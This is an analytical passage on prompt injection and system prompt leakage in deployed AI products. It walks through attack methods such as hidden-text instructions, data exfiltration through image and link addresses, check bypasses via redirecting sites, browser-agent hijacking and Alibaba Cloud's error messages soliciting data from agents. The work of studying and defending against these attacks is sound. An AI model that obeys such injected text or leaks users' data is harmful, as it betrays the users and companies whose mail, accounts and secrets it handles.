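Without a general fix, each new connection can open several new routes for an attack. An assistant that reads from three outside sources and can take three kinds of action has nine routes from outside text to action. Adding one source and one kind of action raises the total to sixteen. To judge whether security is gaining, one would have to compare the routes that vendors open each year with those they close, weighting each by the harm an attacker could do through it.

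### Whether capable models are harder to fool

Newer models resist many known injections better than their predecessors, but attackers are improving too. Steve Wilson, who founded and co-chairs the OWASP project on the security of generative AI, says in the ReversingLabs article that attackers are advancing their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. He gives no figures, so this is an expert's impression. Lbath and colleagues found that models anyone can download reached the scores of closed models on twelve security benchmarks after about eight months. A company that reserves its best model for defenders can therefore expect only a short lead.

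Greater capability also changes what people do with a model. Someone who would not let a 2023 chatbot send email may well let a 2026 agent do it. A fair comparison of an old and a new model would give both the same tools and let equally determined attackers adapt to each.

### What OWASP's incident count can show

The most direct way to check the argument would be to count what goes wrong in practice. OWASP had always ranked AI risks by expert judgement, but for the latest edition of its list it also used records of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Wilson said the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers to sort them, and 6,639 (86%) contained enough detail to be sorted.

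The practitioners' vote still counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the judgment of hundreds of specialists. This weighting mattered most for prompt injection, which came first in the vote but would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone.

OWASP argues that teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect". If OWASP is right, this gives the optimistic argument some support, because the defences would be preventing harm even though the cause remains. But teams would have to maintain those defences indefinitely.

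Alternatively, attacks may succeed but seldom enter the databases. For example, the attacks by Aonan Guan's team worked, but none of the three companies involved assigned a CVE. Unannounced fixes and narrow bounty rules can keep other attacks out of the record, and some victims may never notice they were attacked.

The gap in coverage is an old problem. In 2015 a company used data from the CVE catalogue to announce a surge in SQL injection flaws. The rival vulnerability database OSVDB objected in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (2015) that CVE does not promise to cover every public disclosure. OWASP was also careful about such counts in its 2013 list of web application risks, where it attributed one category's rise to people probably looking harder rather than to the flaw becoming more common.

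The rest of the 2026 ranking also gives some reason to doubt that defences explain the low count of prompt injections. Companies work hard to protect private data too, yet the disclosure of sensitive information ranked high in both the vote and the incident record. If strong defences kept injections out of the record, we would expect them to have done the same for disclosures. The difference may come from how incidents are classified. When an injected email makes an assistant leak a contract, the victim sees a leak, and the record may describe only that. Some injections could therefore be in the incident data, classified by their effects.

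Misinformation fits this explanation. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents. A false answer needs no attacker and is often easy to spot afterwards, so people can report it without knowing how the system works. To recognise an injection, someone has to trace the model's behaviour back to a particular piece of text.

The vote and the incidents matched most closely on excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. According to Invicti, it rose from sixth place to third. That doesn't necessarily mean the number of incidents rose, because a risk's rank also depends on how the other risks moved. Still, it suggests that the premise that new features don't add flaws faster than they are fixed may be wrong.

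Both explanations for the low injection count could be partly true. There are documented cases of under-reporting, but nobody seems to have directly measured how often successful injections reach a vulnerability database. It is also plausible that defences are working, but the low count can't confirm this because under-reporting would produce a low count too. Records of attempted attacks could help distinguish the two explanations. If defences are responsible, well-protected products should show many attempts but few successes, while attacks on poorly protected products should succeed far more often. If under-reporting is responsible, vendors' private files should contain many successful attacks that never became public entries. Companies that run bug bounties already have some of this evidence.

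## System prompt leakage

In February 2023, just after Microsoft launched Bing Chat, Stanford student Kevin Liu got it to print its system prompt. The blog post *Day 10｜Hidden Context Exposure* (chichi0513, 2026) recounts the leak from Ars Technica's coverage. The prompt contained the chatbot's internal code name, Sydney, an instruction not to disclose that name, and other rules about how it should introduce itself and what limits it should respect.

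The direct harm was small, because a code name and some rules of conduct don't give anyone access to a system. But many companies still treated their prompts as confidential, and outsiders kept extracting them. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers attacked 36 commercial AI applications and succeeded against 31, in some cases stealing the prompts. Ten vendors confirmed the flaws.

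### Custom GPTs

In November 2023, OpenAI began letting customers build their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs. The creator writes instructions and can upload files and connect the GPT to outside services. Everyone builds on the same few models, so the instructions and files are most of what a creator adds.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these GPTs kept their instructions private. The sample was a random 5% of a list of 349,000 custom GPTs, minus those no longer available, which left 14,904. An automated tool sent each one prepared requests that tested for seven weaknesses. Of these GPTs, 92.2% leaked their instructions, and nearly a third failed all seven tests.

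The 92.2% includes every GPT that disclosed its instructions, whether they contained the key to a paid service or only a request for recipe suggestions. Ogundoyin and colleagues advise creators to keep sensitive data in an outside system and have the GPT fetch it over a secure connection. OpenAI's settings for outside services already include a separate place for authentication.

### Companies begin to publish

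Anthropic started publishing the system prompts of its Claude chat apps in 2024. xAI published the prompt of its chatbot Grok on GitHub in 2025. The prompts of two coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, are also public because both programs are open source.

Outsiders have published many of the rest. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point to public GitHub collections of extracted prompts, including tool instructions, from Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products. More than 137,000 users have starred, or bookmarked, these collections.

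An attacker gains nothing by extracting a prompt that the company has already published. The company has stopped requiring that the prompt stay secret, which is a sound decision if nothing else depended on its secrecy.

### OWASP's two steps

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that developers should not use it to enforce security. OWASP argues that the real problem is usually a design mistake, such as putting a database password in the prompt or relying on the model to enforce rules about which users may see which records, rather than the leak itself. Hiding the exact wording would not help much, because people can work out many of the rules by using the application and noticing what it refuses to do.

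OWASP took the second step in its 2026 list, published on 3 August. The list renames the category Hidden Context Exposure and extends it to everything the model reads but the user doesn't see. According to Invicti, the additions include tool descriptions, retrieved policy documents, and developer instructions outside the system prompt. The new entry rates such leaks from informational to critical. A critical leak can let an attacker run code on the system or take large amounts of data.

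The new name repairs nothing by itself, but it describes recent leaks better, as two cases from autumn 2026 show.

On 8 October, Dan Saltman of the privacy software company Redact found instructions for an AI in WhatsApp's help pages, in text that browsers did not display. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes reading all 545 pages that the help centre linked to. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Saltman found 102 blocks of hidden instructions on 80 of those pages. One told the AI not to recommend that users contact a data protection regulator, and another told it not to cite data protection law if the user had mentioned a lawyer. WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were for its support chatbot and that a bug had made them public. Nobody had to trick a model to get them. They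 were not in a system prompt, so they would have been hard to classify under OWASP's old name.

The other case is a security test of a company's support assistant, described in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026). The assistant refused every direct question about itself and never revealed its system prompt, so it would have passed a test for system prompt leakage alone. But it disclosed its tool calls, the documents it had retrieved and the output of its safety filter.

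### What the tests of 2026 found

Two large studies tried to measure how well current models keep their system prompts private. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to question the January versions of 41 commercial models, and counted the system prompt as successfully extracted from all 41.

The leaks were less serious than that result suggests. Zheng and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts produced similar descriptions of the prompt. Only Grok, whose prompt was already public, returned the actual text. The agent got detailed rules from 12 models. The other 28 revealed little more than their identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless, which an attacker could have guessed.

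A model can also repeat a false answer. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one. However, when Zheng and colleagues planted their own prompts, and so knew the right answers, consistency correlated closely with accuracy.

They also used planted prompts to test whether a warning helps. On four leading models, they scored how closely the extracted text matched the meaning of the real prompt, with 1 being the same meaning. The average was 0.72 with no protection, 0.68 when the prompt told the model not to reveal it, and 0.59 when the prompt described the known kinds of attack in detail. For Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction slightly increased leakage. Three years after Sydney, telling a model to keep its prompt private still gave little protection.

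Zoppi Serpa and colleagues covered many more models in their November audit. They tested the text models listed on 6 October by OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies. There were 363 after removing duplicates. They gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to get the code. The agent got the code from 296 models, or 86% of those it could test, and failed with 50. It could not test the other 17, for example because they produced only audio.

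The results for individual models are more encouraging than the total. Within several families, the older versions gave up the code and the newer ones kept it:

| Family | Gave up the code | Kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 5, 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4, 4.5, 4.6, 5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 |
| Grok | 4.20, 4.3, 4.5 | 4.6, 4.7 |
| GPT (main versions) | 4, 4.1, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 5, 5.5, 5.6, 6 |

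This is some of the best evidence so far that more capable models are harder to fool. The researcher went back to the last 50 models one at a time, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. But the pattern isn't universal, since three of GPT-5's successors revealed the code even though GPT-5 didn't. Recent models from other companies, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, also revealed it.

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues caution that a success in their audit means only that a model put a user's request above its system prompt at least once, so the 296 models may differ greatly in how often they would do it. The remaining 50 resisted the particular attempts made, but a stronger attacker might have got further with them. The agent making the attempts ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which itself revealed the code when tested.

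The code was also meaningless. A model might protect a string more carefully if the prompt called it a customer's card number, but the audit did not test this. It also did not test whether the models would produce harmful content or how they would behave inside a real product with tools and documents. Some of these limits could make the problem look smaller than it is. For example, only an exact copy of the code counted as a leak, so a model that revealed half of it passed.

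Prompt leakage has probably been mitigated in the newest models. Developers still can't rely on that to keep a password secret, because one successful attack is enough to expose it.

### Moving the secret, or only redescribing it

A company can stop treating its prompt as a secret in two ways, which look much the same from outside. OWASP's entry mentions a bank chatbot whose prompt limits each customer to $5,000 of transactions a day. Suppose a customer who has already sent $4,800 asks to send another $900.

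In a safe design, the model returns a tool call for $900. The bank's payment software looks up which customer is logged in, adds the two amounts, gets $5,700 and rejects the call. The software also holds the payment system's password and uses it only to carry out calls, so the model never reads the password. An attacker who extracts the whole prompt learns the daily limit, which the bank probably tells its customers anyway.

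In an unsafe design, the payment software carries out whatever the model requests, and the limit exists only as a sentence in the prompt. A customer who gets the model to ignore that sentence can send the $900, whether or not the prompt has leaked. If the bank announces that its prompts are not confidential, the money is no harder to take.

The safe design eliminates one flaw, because nobody can extract a password that isn't in the prompt. It only limits the damage if the rest of the prompt leaks. The second bank has merely relabelled the flaw in its announcement. Yet both banks could cite OWASP and turn away researchers who report a leaked prompt. Microsoft's policy of not treating prompt extraction as a vulnerability is therefore reasonable for a product built like the first bank's but misleading for one built like the second's.

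Passwords and permission checks are fairly easy to move out of the prompt because the model doesn't need them to do its work. Much of the other hidden context has to stay. An assistant can't answer questions from a document it hasn't read, so if the document is confidential, the software has to check that the user may see it before giving it to the model. El Yadini's remedy for the support assistant was to filter its answers, because the rules in its system prompt had screened only the questions.

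### How common each case is

No one seems to have counted how many developers have moved their secrets and checks out of the prompt. The audit and the custom GPT study instead measured whether protected text could be extracted, and in the audit the researchers had written that text themselves.

Searching public collections of leaked prompts for passwords and keys could supply part of the answer, although the collections mostly cover well-known products. Permission checks are harder to count, because a spending limit may appear in a leaked prompt whether or not the software also enforces it. Checking enforcement would require reading the code or trying to exceed the limit.

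Indirect evidence suggests that developers still use the unsafe design. SecureFlag, which trains programmers in security, summarises OWASP's 2026 entry as a warning against putting passwords in prompts or relying on the model to enforce critical controls. OWASP gave much the same advice in the previous edition. Experts probably wouldn't repeat it if they thought developers had stopped making the mistake, but this doesn't show how many still do.

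If someone builds a custom GPT with only instructions and uploaded files, they have no software of their own to enforce rules, so any rule they write depends on the model obeying it. Many of these GPTs probably have nothing worth protecting, but those that do need to connect to an outside service to enforce their rules safely.

### The case for keeping prompts private

A good prompt takes work to write, and a competitor can copy it in seconds if it leaks. *LLM07*, a training page from the network security vendor F5, compares the impact of a leaked prompt to that of losing a proprietary application's source code. The comparison fits a custom GPT well, since the instructions may be most of the product. It is weaker for a large service, because copying the prompt doesn't give a competitor the customers, data or connected tools that make the service useful.

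Keeping the system prompt private may also slow attackers down. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, describes attackers who first find out which tools an application has, what it refuses and which roles its users can hold, so that they can design an attack for that application instead of trying a generic one. Meiri's group at the internet company Akamai saw this in research on more than 170 real assistants, some of which refused to give up sensitive information but still revealed how they worked. Akamai sells a product to detect such probing, so it has a commercial interest in people taking the danger seriously, but Zheng and colleagues also regard extraction as the first stage of a larger attack.

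OWASP's point about guessable rules weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. If attackers can learn the rules by watching what the assistant refuses, secrecy only delays them. The delay may still be useful, because it gives the company a chance to notice failed probes. The risk is that developers come to depend on it and put off moving the checks into software.

### The case for publishing them

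The WhatsApp notes are a strong argument for publication because they affected what users could learn about their rights. WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe tells users that they can complain to a regulator, but its chatbot had instructions not to recommend this, and users would probably not have found out without the bug. A WhatsApp spokesman said the company wants its support chatbot to advise on WhatsApp's features, not give legal advice, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), which relays WIRED's report. That is a fair reason to keep a chatbot from interpreting the law, but a weaker one for keeping it from mentioning that a regulator exists.

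The hidden text was gone from the pages by 18 October. This fixed the leak but did not show whether the chatbot still had the same instructions. Users could check this if the company published the instructions.

Publication also discourages developers from putting passwords in prompts and gives them a reason to enforce spending limits elsewhere. Published prompts help researchers check their extraction methods too. Zheng and colleagues compared the text they had extracted from Grok with xAI's published prompt and found a close match, at 0.89 on their scale.

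A score of 0.89 still leaves room for differences, so users mostly have to trust that the published prompt is complete and current. It may also omit the instructions that matter most. WhatsApp's were in notes in help pages, which a company could leave out even if it published its entire system prompt. Publication would help users only if it covered any hidden text that limits what the assistant may tell them. A company could still keep its tool descriptions private, since they help attackers more than they help users.

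## Injection through plugins and web browsing

Greshake and colleagues tested indirect prompt injection on Bing Chat, which was already in public use. In 2023, Bing Chat had a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that could read whatever page the user had open, including text hidden from view. Instructions in the hidden text could steer the chatbot. The researchers wrote that effective mitigations were lacking and warned that the risk would grow as models gained more autonomy.

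### Plugins and what replaced them

ChatGPT's plugins soon gave injected instructions access to users' other accounts. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes two cases from 2023. In one, a web page could make ChatGPT steal a user's email through the plugin from Zapier, a service that links online accounts. The fix added a confirmation box before the plugin sent an email. In the other, a web page could make the Chat with Code plugin turn a user's private GitHub projects public. OpenAI removed that plugin.

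Each repair covered only one plugin. The confirmation box made theft harder if users read what they were approving, and removing Chat with Code closed that route to GitHub. But ChatGPT still read web pages the same way, so any other plugin that could send data or change a setting could do similar harm.

In 2024 OpenAI withdrew plugins, and custom GPTs took over their function. Creators of custom GPTs can define actions, which call outside services much as plugins did. Rehberger notes that actions have the same problem, although creators can now set a flag that makes ChatGPT ask the user before it runs an action. The flag is useful and saves creators from building their own confirmation box, but they still have to set it on the actions that need it. Withdrawing plugins did not remove the flaw, because a web page could still reach an outside account through the model.

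### How an image can carry data out

To steal data, an attacker has to get the model to collect it and then get it out of the system. Many chatbots unintentionally made the second step possible by showing images in their answers. To show an image, the browser requests it from an address the model has written. That address can also contain other text, such as part of the user's conversation, which the site's owner can read in the site's logs. The browser makes the request as soon as the answer appears, so the user doesn't have to click anything. Links can leak data in the same way, but usually only if someone clicks them.

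Rehberger reported this way of leaking data to Microsoft and OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat that May with a setting that generally stopped the browser from loading images, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red.

OpenAI had the report in early April but did not act on it until December. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes the fix. Before showing an image, ChatGPT's web page sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, which classified it as safe or unsafe. OpenAI did not publish how the server decided. Rehberger found that the check still let through some images from unfamiliar sites, enough to leak small amounts of data. Willison (2023) found it odd that OpenAI had not simply blocked all images from outside sites.

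The new check also ran only in the web version. OpenAI's developers had to add it to each app separately, and the iPhone app did not have it. Neither did the Mac app when OpenAI released it in 2024. By then ChatGPT had a memory that carried over between conversations. Rehberger showed that an injected instruction could stay in this memory and make ChatGPT leak everything the user typed from then on. The data got out through the same flaw he had reported the year before, but memory had made that flaw much more harmful.

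Other companies had made the same mistake. Rehberger lists eleven products in which he found and reported the image leak:

| Company | Products |
|---|---|
| Google | Bard, Vertex AI, NotebookLM, AI Studio, Colab |
| Microsoft | Bing Chat, Azure AI, GitHub Copilot Chat |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Claude |
| Discord | Discord's chatbot |

Google's five entries suggest that fixing one product did little to protect the next, even at the same company. Rehberger describes the AI Studio leak as a possible regression, meaning that an earlier protection may have stopped working. New cases kept appearing, and by late 2025 Willison's blog had 41 posts about attacks that steal data through chatbots (Willison, 2025).

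### OpenAI's later checks

Tenable reported another gap in OpenAI's check on 10 December 2024. The check accepted every address on one well-known site, but some of those addresses forwarded visitors to other sites. OpenAI acknowledged the report the same day but had not deployed a fix when Tenable published *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) at least twelve weeks later. Rehberger had shown similar weaknesses at a conference in 2024, and Embrace The Red dates the fix that stopped those attacks to around August 2025.

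Meanwhile, ChatGPT could now read users' mailboxes and open web pages from OpenAI's own servers, so data could leave without passing through the user's browser. On 18 June 2025, the security company Radware reported a flaw it called ShadowLeak in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that investigates a question across many sources. A specially written email could make Deep Research send out data from the user's Gmail account. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

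To stop these attacks, OpenAI prohibited ChatGPT from changing the addresses it was given, so it could no longer add private data to them. But a model can also leak data through its choice of which address to open. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, Radware reported this flaw on 26 September and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

ZombieAgent also exploited a rule that covered only one order of events. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected account such as Gmail, to prevent an email from planting lasting instructions. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use the account. OpenAI had not enforced the broader rule that outside text must not combine the two.

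OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) describes a stricter check. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, which it builds without access to users' conversations or accounts. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise, the software prompts the agent to try another site or warns the user before opening the link.

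This is a better rule because it doesn't depend on a site's reputation. An address that contains a sentence from a private conversation is very unlikely to be in a public index, even on a respected site. The choice of address can still leak a little data, and Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. Rehberger also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of new products, as had already happened with the Mac app.

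Some data leaks happen through other companies' software. Many messaging apps fetch a preview of any link in a message, which sends a request to the site before anyone clicks. Rehberger had listed this problem by 2024. In 2026 the security company PromptArmor found that the personal agent OpenClaw was exposed to it by default when used through Telegram. Someone who checks only the agent or only the messaging app could miss the problem, because it comes from combining them.

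### EchoLeak and the leaks that followed

In 2023, Microsoft fixed a flaw that let data leak from Bing Chat through images, but similar flaws kept appearing in its other assistants. One in Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked data through a link that the user had to click. Rehberger reported it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July.

The EchoLeak attack could steal a company's data through Copilot without an employee clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first known case of prompt injection that could do this in a working commercial product. An attacker only had to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve that email along with the company's internal documents. The email could then make Copilot put confidential data in the address of an image, which the employee's software loaded automatically.

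Microsoft already had three protections against this, and each had a gap. A filter looked for injected instructions but missed an email that read like an ordinary business request. Other code removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise every link format. The browser could load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere. ChatGPT's check had a similar gap, because it allowed a site that redirected visitors elsewhere.

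Aim Security, the company that found EchoLeak, reported it in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June it published an advisory (CVE-2025-32711). Microsoft had no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing more kinds of link and image from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Those restrictions would limit injection as well as data leaks, but Copilot would then ignore some emails that users want it to read.

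In a July post about its defences, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it looks beyond each reported issue to the general class, "including variants". Later reports suggest that it had not yet covered the class. In August 2025, the security company Varonis reported a flaw called Reprompt in Copilot Personal, which Microsoft patched in January 2026. In June 2026, Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which The Next Web calls the second demonstration of the same pattern. SearchLeak affected the enterprise version despite its additional guardrails and could expose emails and authentication codes, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). Microsoft patched it as CVE-2026-42824. In August 2026, Microsoft patched another leak that Varonis had found, in both the personal and business versions (OECD, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed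 Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, 2026).

The three later attacks show some sign of progress because the victim had to open a specially made link, whereas EchoLeak needed only an email. But requiring a single click doesn't add much protection, since people open links all day.

The repairs have not clearly become faster:

| Flaw | Reported | Repaired | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat images | Early 2023 | May 2023 | Under 4 months |
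| ChatGPT images | April 2023 | December 2023 (partly) | 8 months |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot links | February 2024 | July 2024 | 5 months |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months |
| ShadowLeak | June 2025 | August 2025 | 7 weeks |
| Reprompt | August 2025 | January 2026 | 5 months |
| ZombieAgent | September 2025 | December 2025 | 12 weeks |

Seven well-known cases are too few to establish a trend. Still, the typical delay of about four months is close to what Lbath and colleagues found for ordinary software, even though these vendors could update every customer at once.

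### Why code can close an exit but not stop an injection

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Blocking data from leaving through an image request can be deterministic because the model only writes the image's address, and ordinary software controls whether the image loads.

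Suppose the newsletter in the inbox example makes the assistant put the price from the draft contract in an image address. The software that displays the summary checks the address against a list of approved ones, doesn't find it, and leaves the image out. This check doesn't rely on detecting that the newsletter was malicious or that the model was fooled, so it works however cleverly the attacker worded the instruction.

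It is much harder to filter out the injection itself. The filter has to detect whether some text is an instruction that the model should ignore, which depends on what the text means and what the user wants. For example, "Please reply by Friday" may be a detail to include in a summary or a request to act on. Microsoft describes reliable detection as an open research problem. It also points out that people give a model text in order to influence its output, so software can't simply block that influence.

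With the image blocked, the newsletter could still distort the summary. On 22 June 2023, Rehberger reported a flaw of this kind in Google Docs, where text in a document could make the AI features show the user a scam message with a phone number to call. The attack did not need to send data out, because the answer itself was harmful. The issue was still unresolved in December 2024. Rehberger found that vendors generally respond to the risk of misleading output by displaying a notice that AI makes mistakes, which counts as relabelling if they do nothing else.

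To fully block a route for leaking data, the software has to apply the right rule everywhere. ChatGPT's first check had a flawed rule, because it trusted a site that redirected visitors elsewhere, and it was missing from some apps.

Vendors also disagree about whether to block the routes by which data can leak out. Google's Gemini doesn't load images from outside addresses, so the image part of an attack like EchoLeak can't work there. But when the security company Checkmarx reported a similar leak in Copilot Chat, Microsoft did not commit to fixing it, even though a remedy existed, because it did not consider the leak a vulnerability.

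### Comet and ChatGPT Atlas

A browser agent has many more ways to send data out, because its job requires it to open pages, fill in forms and post messages, often on sites where the user is logged in. Blocking all of these actions would leave little for the agent to do.

In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib showed the problem in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent. When a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to the model without distinguishing it from the user's request. In their demonstration, a Reddit comment made Comet read a login code from the user's email and post it in a public reply, so the attacker could take over the user's Perplexity account. A check on image addresses would not have stopped this, because Comet sent the data through an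 ordinary post on a legitimate site.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity released an incomplete fix two days later. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack.

According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Brave found on 1 October that text in a screenshot could also carry instructions to Comet, even if the text was too faint for a person to see. As in the first report, which concerned text on the page itself, Comet failed to separate outside content from the user's request. When Brave published more browser flaws later that month, Willison (2025) could not tell from its post whether the vendors had mitigated them.

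OpenAI released a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, the same month. Kaul Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, says Atlas included several of Brave's security recommendations. For example, it has a logged-out mode, which keeps the agent away from the user's accounts. This limits the damage from an attack even if the model doesn't recognise it, but it also prevents the agent from answering the user's email.

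In December 2025, OpenAI updated Atlas after its own testing found a new class of injections. It had trained an AI attacker to write injections, try them on a simulated agent and learn from the results. In one case, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. After the update, the agent detected the injection and asked the user what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

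Finding attacks before outsiders do is an improvement on waiting eight months to act on a report. But the main repair was to train the model against the attacks found, which only mitigates the problem, and OpenAI said it might never be fully solved. OpenAI also advised users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. The Decoder objects that this makes users responsible for a technical weakness they can't fix. The objection is fair if advice replaces a repair, but OpenAI offered both.

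*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 LayerX, a company that sells browser security, tricked several AI browsing tools, including Atlas and Comet, into revealing credentials. All six tools in the test leaked data, and most of the vendors had not fixed the flaw by the end of the month, according to *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026). Neither Atlas nor Comet had eliminated injection, though how often attacks succeed is a separate question.

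### Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, is an extension (a small program that adds functions to a browser). One of its security flaws was fixed fairly completely, and another was only partly fixed.

The security company Koi reported on 26 December 2025 that any website could send instructions to the extension. Anthropic deployed a fix on 15 January 2026 that made the extension accept messages only from the exact address claude.ai. It closed the report, then reopened it two days later because people with older versions were still at risk through a flaw in another company's software. That company fixed its part on 19 February, which removed the reported route for users of both old and new versions, and Koi retested the whole repair on 24 February.

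But the extension still trusted anything that ran on claude.ai, and other browser extensions can run code there with the user's permission. On 27 April, LayerX reported that an extension could exploit this trust to control Claude, a flaw it named ClaudeBleed. Anthropic released version 1.0.70 on 6 May with more approval requests, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions*. LayerX told CPO Magazine that this was a partial fix that did not address the root cause.

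Anthropic also restricted outside requests to nine fixed tasks, which removed much of the danger because other extensions could no longer send Claude arbitrary text. However, three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar, and were supposed to start when the user clicked. On 21 May, Manifold Security reported that Claude for Chrome did not check whether the click came from a person or another program. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, the repair did not restrict who could request the tasks.

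Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". But it marked that internal report as resolved before 9 June. On 7 July, Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80, eight releases later, and The Hacker News (2026) confirmed this by inspecting the same version. As of 14 July there was no patch, CVE or public advisory. Outsiders could not tell whether "resolved" meant that a fix was coming or that Anthropic had decided to accept the remaining risk.

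The remaining harm depends heavily on whether the user has turned on "Act without asking". By default, a forged click brings up an approval box, and Claude reads nothing until the user agrees. With the setting on, the task runs immediately. Manifold therefore rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with the setting on. Turning it off restores the approval box, though the forged click still works.

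The flaw also worked the same way with Opus, Sonnet and Fable. The extension's own code lacked the necessary check, so a more capable model did not help. Unlike injection in general, this flaw had a simple fix. Manifold said one line of code would reject forged clicks. The difficulty of making models resist injected instructions therefore doesn't explain the slow response.

In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could manipulate Claude's browser agent and those in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

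### Alibaba Cloud's requests to visiting agents

Injected instructions can also come from a company the user has good reason to trust. At the start of December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error messages addressed to the AI agent using it. The messages contained requests for the user's login name and internet address, and for the agent's task, operating instructions and tools. The Hacker News reports in *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) that none of this information was necessary for the developer's requests.

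Alibaba Cloud replied on 2 December that the messages were a security measure against suspected automated abuse. It said the developer's agent had made too many requests, but the developer also got the message after a single request. The company promised to use such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts. There is no evidence that any agent sent the information, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

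The promise is welcome, but it changes only what Alibaba Cloud sends. An agent that would have answered the company's questions may still answer the same questions from another service.

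## Whether falling attack rates amount to a fix

An agent that ignores a request hidden in an error message may follow it on the next run. AI companies therefore measure resistance to prompt injection with an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work in a given test. They publish these rates in system cards, their reports on a new model's abilities and safety.

Some attack rates have fallen steeply. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that no attack had worked in 129 browser scenarios with the company's strongest safeguards on. The Decoder summarised this as near immunity to injection in Anthropic's own software.

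### What a success rate measures

Suppose a tester hides an instruction in the newsletter from the inbox example, runs the assistant 1,000 times and sees it obey five times. The attack success rate is 0.5%. The rate could be much higher if a skilled attacker spent a week rewriting the newsletter, if the assistant read the mail from screenshots, or if the tester switched off a filter that checks incoming messages. The tester also has to decide what counts as a success. Sending the contract to a stranger might be enough, or the assistant might also have to hide this from the user.

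These choices can change the result a lot, even for the same model. In one test by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack worked 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In a public competition on Gray Swan's platform, the model's rate was 0.5%.

### Repeated attempts

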